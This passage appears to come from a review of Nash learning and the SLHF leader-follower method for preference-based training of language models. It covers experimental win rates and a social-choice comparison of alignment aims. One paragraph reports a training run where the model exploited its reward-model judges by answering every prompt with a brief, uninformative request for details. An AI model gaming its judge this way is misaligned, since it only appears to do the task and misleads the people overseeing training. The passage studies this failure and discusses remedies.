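This formula doesn't depend on how often the leader gives y, so the follower has a fixed target. In self-play, by contrast, the best response changes whenever the opponent does. Once the follower's replies are known, each of the leader's answers also has a fixed score, which is its chance of beating the reply. The solution is unique when both penalties are applied. If they are removed, the leader has no reason to randomise, because the follower sees the answer before replying.

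In the three-group example, the follower answers x with z, z with y, and y with x. A vanilla self-play learner makes the same best responses in rock-paper-scissors, but here each step shows the user another answer. If a user wants x and keeps asking for alternatives, independent draws from the Nash policy include x within two attempts 56% of the time and within three attempts 70% of the time. If the leader instead picks the first answer at random and the follower gives the rest, x appears within two attempts 67% of the time and always within three.

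A model that avoided repeating itself would do equally well. The follower also keeps changing its answer only if there is a cycle. If 51% of people prefer y and 49% prefer z, its best reply to y is y again, so the minority never sees z.

To save memory, Pásztor and colleagues train one language model for both roles and distinguish them by the prompt. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt as the leader.
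2. It receives the prompt again with that answer and an instruction to improve it, and answers as the follower.
3. A preference model estimates which answer people would prefer.
4. Training adjusts the model in both roles, usually with five times as much weight on the follower's part.

The first experiments used Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and prompts from HelpSteer2. The judges were the five reward models from the earlier count of cycles. Each figure below is a win rate in percent.

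| Model size | Leader against Nash-MD | Follower against Nash-MD | Follower against leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 50.3 | 59.4 | 60.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7 | 51.1 | 68.7 |
| 3 billion | 36.2 | 49.3 | 68.8 |

The follower clearly beat Nash-MD only at the smallest model size, even though it had a first answer to improve on and Nash-MD did not. At the larger sizes, the follower roughly made up for a weaker leader. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that different settings could strengthen the leader, and the largest leader was still improving when training stopped.

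Training the follower to revise answers helped. Among the smallest models, its revisions of Nash-MD's answers beat the originals in 60% of comparisons, while Nash-MD's own revisions won 49%. The follower had never trained on Nash-MD's answers.

Another test treated each reward model as a single user who picks the best of several answers. The SLHF model won 73.8% of comparisons with the starting model when each gave one answer, and 76.5% when each gave five. Nash-MD's win rate went from 72.6% to 71.8%. The win rate of the model trained on average reward fell from 59.4% to 33.8%, because it often repeated the same refusal to discuss politics, so extra answers added nothing. This supports the idea that the follower offers useful variety, but real users may not judge answers as a reward model for coherence or brevity does.

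A larger experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and took its preferences from a 70-billion-parameter judge. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 8.8% for the starting model, 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, the starting model scored 67.5%, the leader 71.7% and the follower 61.9%. The starting model's score fell to 59.9% when it had to revise an answer, so the longer prompt used for revision may explain the follower's low score. Pásztor and colleagues did not train a Nash-MD model for this comparison. Their convergence guarantee covers only the average policy, and the follower gets no feedback from the user on why they rejected an answer.

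One SLHF run shows how the method can exploit a judge. With equal weight on both roles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model beat its starting model in 85% of comparisons by responding to every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. The reward models for brevity and simplicity favoured such responses. The model found this weakness in the judge during training, without any user trying to exploit it. A remedy based on AlphaStar's exploiters fits this problem better than mixing does. A developer could train models to find answers that the judge overrates, have people check those answers, and correct the judge. However, the repeated ring attacks on KataGo suggest that such corrections might not generalise.

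### Disputes about facts and about aims

Some of the disagreement over Nash learning is about facts, such as how often people's preferences between answers form cycles. Researchers could also measure how well someone's preferences can be predicted from a short question or their past choices. They could have people instead of reward models judge the follower's answers.

Even knowing every vote would not settle which goal to pursue. For example, the three groups could make up 40%, 35% and 25% of users instead of a third each.

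| Aim | Policy | Lowest share of votes against any single answer | Users who get their first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival wins a majority (Nash learning) | 50% x, 20% y, 30% z | 50% | 34.5% |
| Highest average share of votes (reward model) | Always y | 35% | 35% |
| Smallest loss to a reply that has seen the answer (SLHF leader) | Always x | 40% | 40% |
| Probabilities in proportion to group size | 40% x, 35% y, 25% z | 47% | 34.5% |
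| Each user's favourite | Depends on the group | 80% | 100% |

The first four policies have the same information, and each is best by its own standard. Nash learning gives the favourite of the 25% group more probability than the favourite of the 35% group, which is hard to defend as fair representation. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead aims for alignment in proportion to the population, which here lowers the guarantee by about three points. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the reward model's standard tends to select compromises, and critics object that it rewards blandness.

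The last row scores best on both measures, but it is the best choice only if the model should give people what they prefer. For the tone of a letter, it probably should. If x, y and z are three claims about whether a medicine is safe and only x is true, giving everyone their favourite misinforms 60% of users, and the Nash mixture is wrong half the time. The model should answer x however people vote. On a moral question, people may disagree about whether there is a right answer, and so about whether a cycle in the votes is an error to correct or a difference of opinion to respect.
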